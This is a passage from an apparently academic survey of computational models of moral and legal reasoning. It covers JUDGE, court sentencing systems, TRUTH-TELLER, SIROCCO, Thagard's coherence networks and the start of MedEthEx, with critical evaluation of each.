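By 1986 Bain had given JUDGE 55 cases. Some came from real manslaughters and assaults, but he had made up most of them to vary the acts, injuries and degrees of justification. Invented cases are useful for checking how a program works, because the programmer can change one detail, such as who struck first, and see how the sentence changes. They do not show how well the program would handle real court cases, in which witnesses often disagree about such details.

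Bain's paper, like Reeves's papers on THUNDER, relies on worked examples and does not compare any of JUDGE's sentences with those that real judges gave. It is a much shortened version of his thesis, which may include such a comparison. The results would have been hard to interpret, because real sentences reflect guilty pleas and criminal records, which JUDGE ignored. A fairer test would have been to show the Connecticut judges pairs of fights, ask which was worse, and compare their answers with the program's. This would not have required anyone to agree on the right number of years.

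### Sentencing systems for real courts

While Bain was modelling judges, several governments were trying to make sentencing more consistent. In the United States, some states and then the federal courts introduced numerical guidelines, which allowed only a limited range of penalties for each category of offence. Judges disliked the guidelines because they left so little discretion. A computer system that showed judges how other courts had sentenced similar cases seemed a gentler way to achieve consistency.

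*Representations of Knowledge and Discretionary Decision-Making by Decision-Support Systems* (Tata, Wilson and Hutton, 1996) surveys these attempts. It mentions JUDGE, but most of the systems that courts used were much simpler. In a sentencing information system, the judge enters some facts about the offence and the offender, and the computer displays the range of penalties that courts have imposed in similar cases. The judge then decides where the new offender belongs in that range, or outside it. The computer retrieves past cases, as JUDGE does, but a person does the comparison and adjustment.

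A few researchers wanted the computer to do more. Schild (1995), in *Intelligent computer systems for criminal sentencing*, rejected rules as a basis for sentencing advice but accepted cases, and built a prototype to test in Israeli courts. According to Tata and colleagues, its legal knowledge came from a senior judge. Schild recognised that sentencing depends on an enormous amount of everyday common sense, but he left it out because including it was impracticable.

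The Canadian systems did not last. Anthony Doob and N. W. Park's ran for six years in four provinces, but by 1990 only Saskatchewan still had it, and by the end it held only Court of Appeal decisions. Doob thought that judges had made too little use of it because they had little interest in what other trial judges were currently doing, which Canadian legal tradition gave no weight. He also thought that they took their guidance on sentencing from the Court of Appeal, and the computer system had no comparable authority.

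A separate system in British Columbia ran from 1987 to 1992. Its information technology director told Tata and colleagues that its designers had not consulted judges enough, particularly early on, so the judges did not find the information helpful. It was also very expensive, partly because it needed a powerful mainframe. Schild criticized the system for describing each crime by very few characteristics, with no hierarchy that would let a search fall back on broader categories, so it quickly ran out of matching cases.

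New South Wales had more success with a system it began developing in 1988. A Judicial Commission, which was chaired by the state's Chief Justice and also responsible for training judges, ran the system. Log-ins rose steadily, and the commission reported that users liked it. These signs are encouraging, but the reports came from the body in charge, and no one had evaluated the system independently. Log-ins also show only that judges looked at past sentences, not whether doing so changed the sentences they gave.

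Scotland's second most senior judge saw a demonstration of the Australian system and asked the University of Strathclyde to develop one for the Scottish High Court. The Lawyer's *Scots judges back sentencing system* reported that High Court judges had welcomed it, according to the university's own feasibility report. From November 1995, the courts administration paid for a first phase that would deliver the system to up to thirteen judges. Tata and colleagues, who helped develop it, worried that Scotland had no equivalent of the Judicial Commission to defend the system when money was short. *Resolute ambivalence*, an article published in 2000, examined why judiciaries generally do not institutionalise such systems.

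These histories suggest that judges' use of a system depended heavily on who backed it. A better method of comparing cases would not have given the Saskatchewan system the authority of an appeal court, but it might have helped in British Columbia, where judges found the information itself unhelpful.

### What makes two cases similar

Some judges objected that every case is unique, which would make any store of past sentences useless. Tata and colleagues answer with a point the criminologist Roger Hood made in 1962, that judges and magistrates say they rely on experience, and experience can only help if cases are comparable in some respects. It is harder to decide which respects matter.

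Most designers began with the legal name of the offence and then added aggravating and mitigating factors. Tata and colleagues think this misrepresents how judges reason. A label such as robbery covers everything from trivial to very serious crimes, and what a factor means depends on the rest of the case. In one English study, most judges described sentencing as a matter of instinct, experience or hunch. Other research found that experienced lawyers often reach a provisional answer early and then look for arguments to support it. The Scottish system's developers therefore tried classifying crimes by the types that judges seem to have in mind, which might split one legal offence into several or merge different offences.

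This criticism applies only partly to JUDGE. The program used the statute as one feature, but it also represented a fight as a sequence and interpreted each blow in light of the one before, so a stabbing could count as retaliation or self-defence. The criticism applies more to the adjustment stage, where JUDGE took a little off Tim's sentence because David had started the fight and added more because Tim had used a knife, treating these as separate amounts. Someone who looked at the fight as a whole might think that being attacked and knocked down partly explains why Tim reached for the knife, in which case one fact should not lower the sentence while the other raises it.

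Tata and colleagues also point out that police, witnesses and prosecutors each select and simplify the facts before a sentencing judge sees them. Prosecutors also draft charges in standard forms. A computer that finds two cases similar may be responding partly to similarities in how they were described. JUDGE's input was even simpler, a list of blows with no doubt about who struck them.

### Precedents for a language model

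A language model could use remembered cases without anyone first turning them into features. A program would store past cases and their decisions as ordinary text, retrieve the ones most like a new case, and put them in the model's prompt with an instruction to decide consistently. Unlike training on a large set of judgments, this leaves the model unchanged and lets people add, correct or remove a precedent at any time.

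A language model could take in a whole account of Tim's fight, including details that Bain's features leave out, which would bring it closer to the holistic comparison that Tata and colleagues wanted. But its comparison would be harder to inspect, because its written explanation may not describe what determined its answer. JUDGE printed the steps that produced the sentence it gave, so a reader can find the fault in how it treated escalation.

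The first cases would matter here too. If people chose the precedents and decided them beforehand, they could at least argue about them openly. If the program added the model's own decisions to the store, an early mistake could become a precedent for later decisions, as it could in JUDGE. A developer could check for this by presenting the same cases in different orders, and by replacing a few of the first decisions to see how many later ones changed.

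## Comparing reasons and retrieving principles across cases

JUDGE compared crimes to set a prison sentence. But someone deciding whether to tell the truth needs a comparison that shows which reasons from a similar case apply again and whether they are as strong this time. McLaren and Ashley wrote two programs to help with this. TRUTH-TELLER compares the reasons in two dilemmas about honesty, and SIROCCO finds past rulings and principles that bear on a new problem in engineering ethics.

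### The revival of casuistry

Catholic theologians practised casuistry for centuries, but it got a bad name in the 1650s, when the French philosopher Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of finding excuses for almost anything. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the ethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that such abuses did not discredit the method. Both men had worked with an American commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s. Its members often agreed about what researchers could do in a type of case but disagreed about which principle justified it. Jonsen and Toulmin took this as a sign that people can be surer of their judgments about cases than of any theory.

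This suited McLaren and Ashley, who regarded ethics as a "weak analytic domain". In such a domain, people have to justify their decisions with arguments because they cannot prove them, and law is another example. For a procedure they turned to the medical ethicist Carson Strong, who in 1988 proposed five steps for dealing with a moral problem:

1. Identify the general principles that bear on the situation and the duties that come with the person's role.
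2. Identify the possible courses of action.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each course of action, find a model case, real or invented, in which it would be justified, and name the principle that justifies it.
5. Compare the problem with the model cases and decide which one it is closest to.

McLaren and Ashley's inexperienced lawyer, Victor, can illustrate the steps, with model cases invented for this example. A client needs a complex legal transaction that Victor has never handled. He can admit his inexperience or keep quiet. The relevant principle is that clients should have the information they need, and Victor also has a lawyer's duty to look after his client. Such cases differ in how much depends on the professional's skill and how easily someone could correct a mistake. A surgeon about to attempt a dangerous operation for the first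 time should tell the patient, but a plumber need not mention that he has never fitted this brand of tap. Victor's case is closer to the surgeon's because the transaction is complex.

The comparison would be harder if the transaction were complex but any mistake would cost only a few dollars. Victor would then resemble the surgeon in one respect and the plumber in another. The five steps, as McLaren and Ashley summarise them, include no rule for deciding which resemblance matters more.

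Ashley had worked on a legal version of this problem in the 1980s, when he built the program HYPO for his doctorate at the University of Massachusetts. HYPO described trade secret disputes along dimensions, which are ways in which a change in the facts strengthens or weakens one side's claim. One dimension was how many times a company had disclosed its own secret, since each disclosure weakens its complaint that a rival stole it. Given a new dispute, HYPO retrieved precedents, ranked them by relevance and chose the best ones for each side. It then constructed an argument in three steps: a point, a counterpoint and a rebuttal. It also made up variations on the facts to explore the strengths and weaknesses of each side's position. Rissland and colleagues explain that courts should decide similar cases similarly, but that this standard doesn't define similarity, which can depend on the outcome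 a lawyer wants. HYPO argued for both sides, as TRUTH-TELLER later did.

### What TRUTH-TELLER started from

TRUTH-TELLER made the kind of comparison that the fifth step of Strong's method requires, but it did not carry out the whole method. A person had to choose and describe both cases. Each description listed the person deciding whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision would affect. It also included their relationships, the decision-maker's options, and the reasons for each.

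The program had about 80 relationships, which it could group under broader headings such as "high trust" or "authority". It also arranged reasons in a hierarchy, with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these four on Bok's book, and every other reason was a more specific version of one of them.

In their main example, McLaren and Ashley compared Victor with Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. The question is whether he should tell the league. These are the reasons the program had for each man:

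| | Victor, the lawyer | Terry, the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know about a professional's inexperience; possible future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules of the game |
| Reasons to keep quiet | Money; professional status | A competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

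### Aligning and qualifying reasons

In the first phase, alignment, the program matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Two reasons can match exactly or by coming under the same general reason. For example, Victor's client has a right to disclosure and Terry's opponents have a right to a game played by the rules. The program aligns these reasons because both come under fairness. Terry's wish to set an example for the children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

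In the second phase, qualification, the program labels each reason's strength by how critical the consequences are and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. It also labels a reason altruistic if it benefits someone other than the person deciding, and principled if an ethical principle supports it. For example, the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience rests on the principle that professionals should disclose inexperience to people who depend on them. The program labels this reason principled and altruistic, with high trust and duty because Victor is the client's lawyer. Its criticality is average because the story includes no critical consequences. Terry's fairness reason gets the same labels, except that trust and duty are average because a coach has no special relationship with the players on other teams.

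The program then compares the aligned reasons. It counts one reason as stronger than another if either of these conditions holds:

- The reason is more critical.
- The reason ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none of them.

Victor's fairness reason is stronger than Terry's under the second condition because it ranks higher on trust and duty and the same on the other two.

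This test avoids a problem with THUNDER's ranking of values. Nobody has to decide whether trust matters more than altruism, or by how much, because under the second condition the program rates one reason stronger only when nothing favors the other. But often it can't rate either reason stronger. This happens when one reason involves more trust and the other is altruistic, and people most need help with conflicts of this kind.

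As McLaren and Ashley state it, the test can also contradict itself by making each of two reasons stronger than the other. A stranger's reason to warn someone that a bridge is about to collapse is more critical than Victor's reason to admit his inexperience, so it is stronger by the first condition. Victor's involves more trust and duty, and both reasons are altruistic and principled, so his is stronger by the second condition, which ignores criticality. The program probably avoided most such contradictions because it handled separately any cases that differed greatly in criticality.

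### Choosing what to say about Victor and Terry

The third phase, marshaling, selects the points for the text. The program first assigns the pair of cases to one of five types:

- The cases share reasons for telling the truth and also for not telling it.
- The cases are alike because both could have critical consequences.
- The cases share reasons for one of the two actions but not for both.
- The cases have no similar reasons for the same action.
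- The cases are hard to compare because the consequences of one are much more critical.

The type determines which points come first. Victor and Terry both have fairness as a reason to tell the truth and benefit as a reason to keep quiet, so they belong to the first type. For this type, the program starts with the similarities and then argues about which person has the stronger basis for telling the truth. In the last phase, interpretation, it turns the selected points into English by following a stored network of sentence patterns, with a different part for each type.

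The resulting text has one argument that telling the truth has better support in Victor's case, which is the higher level of trust and duty between him and his client. It has four arguments for Terry:

1. He would be setting the children an example.
2. His reason for keeping quiet is weaker, because the advantage to the team is probably small.
3. His reasons for telling the truth are all principled, whereas Victor's include goodwill for future benefit.
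4. His reasons are purely altruistic, whereas Victor has a selfish one.

The third and fourth arguments are questionable. The goodwill gives Victor an additional reason to be honest, yet the program counts it against him. If a programmer deleted that reason, all of Victor's remaining reasons would benefit his client, and Terry's advantage in altruism would disappear. A selfish motive may affect how much credit Victor deserves for being honest, but it doesn't weaken the client's claim to know. The program doesn't separate judging a person's motives from deciding what he should do.

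The text also leaves out two reasons that are in the program's own description of the cases: the possible harm to Victor's client and the distress that the truth would cause Sammie. The first omission is serious, since Victor's inexperience matters largely because he might handle the transaction badly. A user who relied on the text would see only that the client has a right to the information.

### Victor and the murderer

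McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor's case with Josh's. A man who has killed two of his three ex-wives asks Josh where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. Josh recognises him from the newspaper as a murderer.

Victor's description is unchanged, but the program classifies this pair as one in which one case is much more critical. It first states that a life depends on Josh's decision, so the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It gives two reasons for Josh not to tell the truth, the danger to Judy and the distress a murder would cause her family. It then lists Victor's reasons on both sides and calls them far less critical. This time the program does not argue about who has the stronger reason to be honest.

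This is a sensible response to the difference in stakes. It would be absurd to point out that Victor's relationship with his client involves more trust than Josh's with a murderer. A casuist would still want to compare the two cases, because Josh's is a clear example of when someone may conceal the truth. Josh has to keep quiet to protect someone else's life. That justification is missing in Victor's case, because his silence protects only his income and status.

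Strong's method depends on this kind of comparison, and many of the clearest model cases are clear because the stakes are so high. TRUTH-TELLER would class them as hard to compare with ordinary dilemmas, which would make them less useful to people like Victor.

### The five ethicists

McLaren and Ashley tested the program by asking five ethicists to grade its texts. In the first part, the ethicists read 20 texts in which the program compared randomly chosen pairs of cases. They also read one text by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that some of the texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many. They graded each text from 1 to 10 for reasonableness, completeness, and sensitivity to context.

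In the second part, they graded five more of the program's texts as a set. All five compared Victor with someone else, and the set included the comparisons with Terry and Josh. The mean grades were as follows.

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five program texts about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

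The human average depends heavily on one text, which scored 9, 8.8 and 8.8. The other human text's grades work out to 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, much closer to the program's, and two of the program's texts scored higher than it on all three measures. Two human texts are too few to show how far the program was behind a typical graduate student or professor.

McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that they had too few human texts and that the people and the program had compared different pairs of cases, so a human text might have scored higher because its author had an easier pair. They thought it was too early for a stricter design. They mainly wanted to find out whether the program's comparisons were at least "within range" of human ones and how to improve the program, and they concluded that it was "somewhat successful". They suggested that grades may have been higher in the second part because reading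 five comparisons of the same case helped the ethicists understand what the program was supposed to do. The increase therefore doesn't show that these texts were better.

McLaren and Ashley thank five people for taking part, including Carson Strong, whose method had inspired the work. He was therefore well qualified to judge the comparisons, but he may also have been more sympathetic to the approach than other ethicists. Branting used a stronger design to evaluate his legal reasoning program, GREBE. According to Rissland and colleagues, an expert graded its analyses and those of law students without knowing which were which, and GREBE's compared favourably.

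The ethicists' written comments identified two weaknesses. One, raised by several of them, was that the program treated the facts as fixed. It could not work out what Victor should do if an experienced colleague agreed to check his work, or if his client could not afford anyone else. People often resolve a dilemma by changing the facts in this way. McLaren and Ashley thought the program would need a more elaborate representation of people, actions and reasons to vary the facts, and they considered borrowing HYPO's method for doing so.

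The ethicists also questioned matches between reasons that shared only a general heading. One objected that the program had connected professional status with financial gain as ways of "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley wondered whether the hierarchy needed a more specific heading, such as selfish benefits from a job, or whether people don't think about ethical dilemmas in such general terms.

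### Principles defined by their cases

TRUTH-TELLER needed a person to choose the second case, but McLaren's next program, SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes), searched for relevant cases itself. It was intended for engineers and engineering students, and it used the published rulings of a board run by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American professional body. The society created the board in 1954 to give opinions on how its code of ethics applies in specific circumstances, and seven licensed engineers serve on it.

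An engineer can accept a principle in the code, such as the duty to put public safety first, and still not know whether it requires him to report a client who refuses to repair a dangerous building. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult or impossible to define ethical principles intensionally and then deduce what they require. An intensional definition states the conditions that something has to meet, as when a textbook defines a triangle as a closed figure with three straight sides.

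But experts who explain a ruling often link a principle to particular facts. A board might write that an engineer failed to put public safety first because he knew about a structural fault and told nobody who could act on it. Each explanation is an example of what the principle covers, and together the examples form an extensional definition, which consists of instances instead of conditions. SIROCCO stored these links and used them to find principles for new cases.

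A person had to describe each case in a form the program could use. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) presents a limited language for these descriptions and a web tool that helped people use it consistently. It also reports a test of how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in a description, which was important given Shultz's concern that people would encode the same case differently.

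The descriptions included the order of events, which often matters in ethics. An engineer who warns a client about a fault before signing the plans has acted very differently from one who signs first and warns the client after the building is up, though a list of facts without their order would be the same for both. McLaren and Ashley (2011) later revisited this feature for its lessons about legal reasoning in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*

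### A case in two stages

SIROCCO retrieved cases in two stages. It first selected candidates from the stored rulings, then used structural mapping, which matches the people and events in one case with those in another so that the relations between them correspond. An engineer who reports a client to a regulator would match another engineer who does the same, but not a client who reports an engineer to a regulator, even though both cases involve the same three parties and a report.

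A recent ruling by the NSPE board, Case 24-2, can show how this method works, although SIROCCO never processed it. A client asks for an AI-generated design, and an engineer who lacks competence in AI uses it anyway, without verifying the result. Suppose that SIROCCO's memory contained an earlier ruling about an engineer who approved a junior colleague's drawings in a field he did not know. Suppose also that the board had said this violated the principle that engineers should work only within their competence, and had linked that principle to his lack of knowledge of the field and his approval of the drawings.

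1. A person describes the new case as a sequence of events. The client makes the request, and the engineer then uses the AI's design without checking it.
2. The first stage selects the earlier ruling as a candidate because the two descriptions have facts in common, such as an engineer's lack of competence.
3. The second stage matches the engineers with each other, the AI system with the junior colleague, and the use of the design with the approval of the drawings.
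4. The facts linked to the principle in the earlier ruling now have counterparts in the new case, so the program suggests the principle and cites the ruling.

The user has to decide whether the comparison is a good one. An engineer can ask a junior colleague to explain a calculation, but the colleague has professional duties that an AI system lacks. This difference might make checking the AI system's work even more important. The user can use the mapping to see where to look for the difference, but must judge how much it matters.

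### How well SIROCCO retrieved

McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked the links between principles and facts, and with a program that searched the full text of cases. He reports that the links helped SIROCCO predict which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems, and that SIROCCO with the links outperformed the text search.

The first comparison is more informative because the two versions differed only in whether they used the links. If the full version did better, the experts' explanations contained information that the facts of the cases alone did not. The comparison with text search was less even because SIROCCO worked from descriptions that a person had already prepared in its special language. Part of its advantage may have come from that person's choice of facts.

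This kind of prediction shows whether the program can find what experts would cite, but the experts may be wrong. McLaren and Ashley drew on volumes of rulings that begin in 1958. According to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the ethics code, the law and regulations have changed. A program could therefore retrieve an old ruling correctly and still give bad advice. A developer could reduce this risk by storing each ruling's date and the version of the ethics code it relied on.

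Even the best match in SIROCCO's memory could be a poor one. In *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, McLaren and Ashley (2001) concluded that it would sometimes be better for the program to report that it lacked the knowledge to suggest anything, and they added three rules to help determine when it should. This safeguard is important because a user may take any ruling the program displays as a sign that the board has dealt with the problem.

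Preparing the descriptions by hand was slow, and newer work uses a language model for much of it. Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, describe a program that builds on McLaren's approach and uses the same board's rulings. The language model reads the text of a case and extracts nine kinds of item, including roles, obligations, actions and events. Formal definitions limit what counts as each kind, and a person reviews the results.

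For Case 24-2, ProEthica extracted more than 130 items. It identified a conflict between delivering on time and validating the work, and listed alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist or declining the project. It also compared the case with 23 similar precedents. The list of alternatives partly answers the ethicists' "what if" complaint about TRUTH-TELLER, but it doesn't show how each alternative would change the judgment.

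In Rauch and Weber's example, the reviewer edited five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one chain of causes. A person checking so many items may miss errors, particularly facts that the language model left out, since these don't appear on the screen. Their paper describes only this case and gives no figure for how often reviewers miss errors.

### Advice or a decision

McLaren's programs left decisions to people, and *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* describes three difficulties that help explain why. Abstract principles are hard to apply by deduction. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is best, and computing any of them would require simplifying assumptions. People's moral beliefs also vary, are not fully understood, and are often closely tied to religion.

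A program that decides cases must overcome all of these difficulties. Its programmer must choose a theory, or at least a way of weighing reasons, for everyone who will use it. A program that retrieves rulings can leave more of these choices to its users. Two engineers who disagree about ethical theory could both learn from the same ruling and still reach different conclusions about their own case.

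Advice also lets the user consider facts that the program lacks. TRUTH-TELLER's description of Victor does not include whether his client is a large company with its own lawyers or someone selling the family home. Victor knows which it is and can take it into account when he reads the program's reasons. If he received only a verdict, he would have to guess whether the missing fact would have changed it. Victor also owes the duty to his client, and he could hardly fulfill it by keeping quiet and citing the program's verdict as his reason.

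A critic could answer that a program which only lists considerations avoids the hard part. Victor probably already knows that his client would want to hear about his inexperience and that he might lose the work by mentioning it. He needs help deciding which matters more, and the program doesn't provide it. The format may even have made TRUTH-TELLER look better than it was, because a text with arguments on both sides is likely to seem reasonable and the ethicists had no verdict to disagree with.

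A partial reply from McLaren's work on SIROCCO is that finding the relevant considerations can itself be hard. If principles do not determine which facts they cover, an engineer may believe firmly in public safety without realising that it bears on the report in front of him. He may see the connection only after reading a past ruling, and then have little left to weigh. This is a good defence of SIROCCO, which searched a large body of rulings that few engineers would know well. It is less convincing for TRUTH-TELLER, whose dilemmas were short and whose reasons most readers could have listed themselves.

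Leaving the decision to a person also doesn't make the advice neutral. A reader who sees one argument for Victor and four for Terry may just count them, although two of the four depend on treating an extra reason for honesty as a weakness. The text also left out the possible harm to Victor's client, which might have changed the reader's mind. The designer of an adviser decides which considerations users see and in what order, and users may find these choices harder to notice than a wrong verdict.

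Some evidence from law suggests that a program can help people reason without deciding for them. CATO, a successor to HYPO, taught law students to argue from precedents. If a student cited a case that an opponent could beat with a more relevant one, the program produced the opponent's argument to explain the mistake. Rissland and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment CATO taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. This is not an independent assessment, because Ashley, one of those colleagues, helped develop CATO. Learning to argue for a client is also different from learning to make good moral decisions. A comparable experiment in ethics could give students unfamiliar dilemmas, let half of them use the program, and check whether they noticed considerations that the others missed. It would not show whether they weighed those considerations well.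 Later programs such as MedEthEx and MoralDM addressed that problem by choosing between the options.

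## Settling conflicts between moral considerations

TRUTH-TELLER left Victor to weigh his client's right to know against his own income. THUNDER let ethical reasons override pragmatic ones, but it had no rule for choosing between two ethical reasons, as in the case where John robs a bank to pay for a friend's operation.

Researchers later developed three procedures for deciding such cases. The philosopher Paul Thagard looked for the set of claims that fit together best. Michael and Susan Anderson had a program learn a principle from cases on which ethicists agreed. Morteza Dehghani and his colleagues at Northwestern University imitated people's refusal to trade certain values, such as human life, for anything else.

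### Claims that fit together

Philosophers often say that a moral view should be coherent, but they rarely say how to measure coherence. *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines it exactly, starting with a set of claims and a list of links between pairs of them. A positive link joins two claims that fit together, and accepting both or rejecting both satisfies it. A negative link joins two claims that conflict, and accepting only one satisfies it. Each link has a weight for its strength. The most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected claims that satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

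Thagard applied this definition to ethics in *Ethical coherence* (1998), using four kinds of coherence. Deductive coherence links a principle to the judgments that follow from it, and explanatory coherence links factual claims to the evidence for them. Deliberative coherence links actions to the goals they serve, and analogical coherence links similar cases.

One of his examples was whether Paul Bernardo, a Canadian who murdered two teenage girls, should be executed. Thagard's network for this question was fairly large, but four claims are enough to show the method:

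- Principle: capital punishment is wrong.
- Innocence: the state must not risk killing innocent people.
- Life: human life has great value.
- Execution: Bernardo should be executed.

Innocence has a positive link to Principle. Life has positive links to both Principle and Execution, because both sides of the death penalty debate appeal to the value of life. Opponents say that life is too valuable for the state to take, and supporters say that murder deserves the gravest punishment because life is so valuable. Principle and Execution have a negative link.

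There are 16 ways to divide four claims into accepted and rejected, and none satisfies all four links. Rejecting only Execution satisfies three links, and so does accepting only Life and Execution, so these two divisions tie if the links have equal weights. The definition also creates ties because swapping the accepted and rejected claims never changes the total. Accepting only Execution therefore scores the same as rejecting only Execution. Something other than the links has to break these ties.

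### Running the network by hand

Thagard usually computed coherence with a network in which each claim is a node. A node's activation is a number between −1 and 1, and the program accepts the claim if this number ends up above zero. The network resembles a neural network, but a person sets its weights instead of training it.

In each cycle, the program first works out the net input to every node by multiplying each neighbour's activation by the weight of the link and adding the results. Thagard and Verbeurgt note that several formulas will do for the next step. A common one is:

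- if *net* is above 0: new *a* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *net* × (1 − *a*)
- otherwise: new *a* = *a*(1 − *d*) + *net* × (*a* + 1)

Here *a* is the node's activation and *d* is a small decay rate, such as 0.05. The last factor in each line keeps the activation within its limits.

Suppose every positive link has a weight of 0.4, the negative link has a weight of −0.6, and all four nodes start with an activation of 0.1. Principle gets 0.04 from Innocence, 0.04 from Life and −0.06 from Execution, so its net input is 0.02. Its new activation is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.113. Execution gets 0.04 from Life and −0.06 from Principle, so its net input is −0.02 and its activation falls to 0.1 × 0.95 − 0.02 × 1.1, or 0.073. The program updates all the nodes at once, then repeats the calculation with the new values.

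| Cycle | Principle | Innocence | Life | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.67 | −0.70 |
| Settled | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.29 | −0.90 |

Principle wins because it has two supporting claims and Execution has one. The small positive starting value also breaks the tie between each view and its opposite. After about a hundred more cycles the values stop changing, and the network rejects the execution.

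The final value for Life is odd. It drops from 0.67 to 0.29 because Life is still linked to Execution, which the network has rejected. A person who opposes executing Bernardo would not normally become less sure that human life is valuable, but would deny that its value justifies the execution. The network cannot do this, because its links stay fixed and work equally in both directions, so rejecting a conclusion always counts against the claims that supported it.

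A network of 100 claims has more than 10³⁰ possible divisions, too many to check one by one. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists have no efficient exact method and doubt that one exists. The network only approximates the best division. It can settle on one that no small change would improve but that is not the best overall, and it is not guaranteed to settle at all. In practice, ECHO, Thagard's program for judging scientific and legal explanations, always settled within 200 cycles, even with more than 150 claims. A different algorithm guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum weight, and on Thagard and Verbeurgt's test problems it gave the same answers as the network except when there were ties.

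Updating all the nodes together also avoids a fault in JUDGE, whose sentences could depend on the order of its cases. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a simpler method that accepts or rejects claims one at a time and can accept the wrong one just because it came first. They suggest that people with limited attention may reason partly this way.

### Coherent but wrong

The usual objection to coherence is that a set of claims can fit together and still be wrong. A slaveholder might believe that some people are naturally suited to slavery, that they are happier as slaves, and that the law rightly protects his property. Each belief supports the others, and a network containing only these claims would accept all of them.

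Thagard and Verbeurgt first answer a related complaint, that coherence is circular because each claim rests on others that rest on it. They reply that the network evaluates all the claims simultaneously, so no chain of reasoning returns to its starting point. Their reply explains how claims can depend on one another, but it doesn't resolve the slaveholder case, because the network would evaluate the slaveholder's beliefs simultaneously too.

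On the question of truth, Thagard answers that coherence has to include evidence. Thagard (1989) explains that ECHO gives statements of observations some acceptability of their own, so a theory that ignores them loses support. In *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, Thagard (2006) accepts that coherence does not always lead to truth. He argues that explanatory coherence leads at least to approximate truth when the explanations describe mechanisms, meaning how the parts of a thing produce what it does.

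That argument is about science, but it helps with part of ethics, because a network can link moral claims to factual ones. Evidence about how enslaved people lived would undermine the slaveholder's claim that they were happier in slavery, and so remove that support for his moral claims. The same evidence would not affect someone who accepts that enslaved people suffer but thinks their suffering doesn't matter. No observation contradicts that person, so to reject this view the network needs a moral claim with some acceptability of its own, which somebody has to choose.

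The choice can determine the verdict. Suppose a programmer treats revulsion at Bernardo's crimes as a kind of moral observation and links Execution, with a weight of 0.4, to an extra node whose activation stays at 1. The four-claim network then settles the other way, accepting the execution and rejecting Principle. It also rejects the claim that the state must not risk killing innocent people, because that claim is linked only to Principle. Most supporters of the death penalty would be unhappy to see that claim rejected.

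Many moral philosophers would defend a more careful version of the method, reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. People using it adjust their principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other, in light of relevant arguments and theories. They can therefore add a claim or drop a mistaken link, which the network cannot do for itself. *Computational models of ethical decision-making* (2017) combines reflective equilibrium with several kinds of coherence in a constraint satisfaction model for automated systems that work with people. The model assesses several ethical principles together so that the balance between them can vary with the context.

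### The patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons started from the theory of duties that the British philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that none of them always comes first. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across an injured cyclist on the way, you should help the cyclist, though you still owe your friend an explanation. Ross gave no procedure for working out which duty is stronger and left that to judgment.

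The Andersons and Chris Armen built MedEthEx in the mid-2000s to provide a procedure for one kind of medical dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health care worker has recommended, the worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's standard work on medical ethics bear on this choice: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good.

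The program used a score from −2 to +2 for how far each action would violate or satisfy each duty. The score combined how intense the effect would be, how long it would last and how many people it would affect. Reeves had named similar factors but had not combined them into a number.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting his decision scores +2 on autonomy, because it fully respects his choice, but −2 on avoiding harm and −2 on doing good. Trying again to change his mind scores −1 on autonomy, because it questions his decision without overriding it, and +2 on each of the other duties. The program compares the two actions by subtracting one set of scores from the other. Trying again is 3 points worse on autonomy and 4 points better on each of the other two duties.

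Now suppose the patient refuses the same antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines. His decision is not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 on autonomy and the difference shrinks to 2 points. The table adds two more cases scored the same way.

| Why the patient refuses, and what | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief; a life-saving antibiotic | −3 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
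| Irrational fear; a life-saving antibiotic | −2 | +4 | +4 | Try again |
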